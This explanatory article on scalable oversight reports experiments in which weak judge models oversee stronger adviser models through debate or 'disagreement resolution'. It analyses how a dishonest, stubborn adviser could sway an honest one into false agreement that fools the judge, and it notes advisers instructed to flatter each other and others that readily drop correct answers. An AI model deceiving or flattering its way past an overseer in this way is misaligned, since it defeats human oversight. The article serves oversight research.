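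The team used 620 difficult questions, from graduate-level science to *Humanity's Last Exam*, on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at first. Unlike in the debates about stories, the judge could see everything the advisers could. The judges were GPT-4o mini and Gemma-3-4B, both much weaker than the advisers. In a simpler comparison, the judge read two sets of arguments that the advisers had written independently.

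| Advisers | Judge alone | Two independent answers | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of advisers, judge and question set. But debate was a weak baseline, since tossing a coin between the two answers would have scored 50%. Reading two independent answers beat debate in 8 of the 12 combinations and beat disagreement resolution in three, all with GPT-4o and Claude.

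A developer who knew which adviser was stronger could also have scored 64.6% by always accepting its first answer. The discussions still had some value, because when the team selected questions so that each adviser was right about half the time, disagreement resolution averaged 59%, compared with 42% for debate.

### Who does the judging

The advisers agreed on at least 96% of the questions by the end. GPT-4o mini, the judge, then accepted 605 of 607 agreed answers, although more than 200 of them were wrong. It barely distinguished correct agreed answers from wrong ones, so the advisers were in effect deciding the outcome.

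This also explains how the results varied with the judge. If *q* is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the advisers still disagree, then

accuracy ≈ *P*(both advisers right) + *P*(advisers still disagree) × *q*.

In a debate the advisers always disagree, so accuracy is *q*, and a better judge helps a lot. In disagreement resolution they still disagree at most 4% of the time, so raising *q* from 50% to 100% adds no more than two points. With GPT-4o and Claude as advisers, disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These differences are small and come from one pair of advisers, but the formula gives a good reason to expect debate to overtake disagreement resolution as judges improve.

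If the advisers are the judges, how well they themselves track the truth matters most. The published shares of each kind of move imply the following rates per turn.

| Adviser | Gave up a wrong answer | Gave up a right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-4.6 | 69% | 59% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 48% | 27% |

GPT-4o gave up almost any answer when another model disagreed. Only Kimi abandoned wrong answers much more often than right ones, which may be why its pair did best.

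### If one adviser never gives way

The Chicago team assumes that the advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They write that a dishonest model would make debate and disagreement resolution similarly vulnerable, but they don't test this, and disagreement resolution may be more vulnerable. An honest opponent in a debate keeps objecting to the end, whereas in disagreement resolution a stubborn adviser may persuade the honest one, so that the judge sees two advisers who agree.

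Suppose one adviser never changes its answer and is right half the time, and that the judge accepts any agreement. Let *g* be the probability that the honest adviser gives way when the stubborn one is right, and *h* the probability that it gives way when the stubborn one is wrong. Giving way to a right answer rescues the cases that the judge would have got wrong, and giving way to a wrong answer loses the cases that the judge would have got right, so

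accuracy = *q* + ½[*g*(1 − *q*) − *hq*].

If *q* is the same in both formats, disagreement resolution beats debate only when *g*/*h* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). If the judge is right 60% of the time, the honest adviser must give way to right answers more than 1.5 times as often as to wrong ones. GPT-4o's single-turn rates would lower accuracy from 60% to about 51%, while Kimi's would raise it to about 61%. If the stubborn adviser is always wrong, giving way can only lower accuracy.

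The team's experiments include no adviser of this kind. In the closest variants, they told one adviser to flatter the other into agreeing, or had it send the most persuasive of up to four drafts. Accuracy on 126 science questions stayed between 67% and 71%, with no clear effect. But these advisers still started from their own sincere answers and were free to change them. The team lists assigned positions as future work. An experiment with assigned positions would measure *g* and *h* directly and show whether the judge ever notices that an honest adviser has given in to a bad argument.

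Disagreement resolution also leaves out the part of adversarial collaboration that depends least on anyone conceding, in which opponents say in advance what would prove them wrong. A judge could ask each adviser for such a test before the discussion, then run it or have a computer run it. In the puzzle, GPT-4o would have had to produce an equation that uses 6 and all four numbers. A dishonest adviser might propose a test it expects to pass, so its opponent would have to accept the test too.
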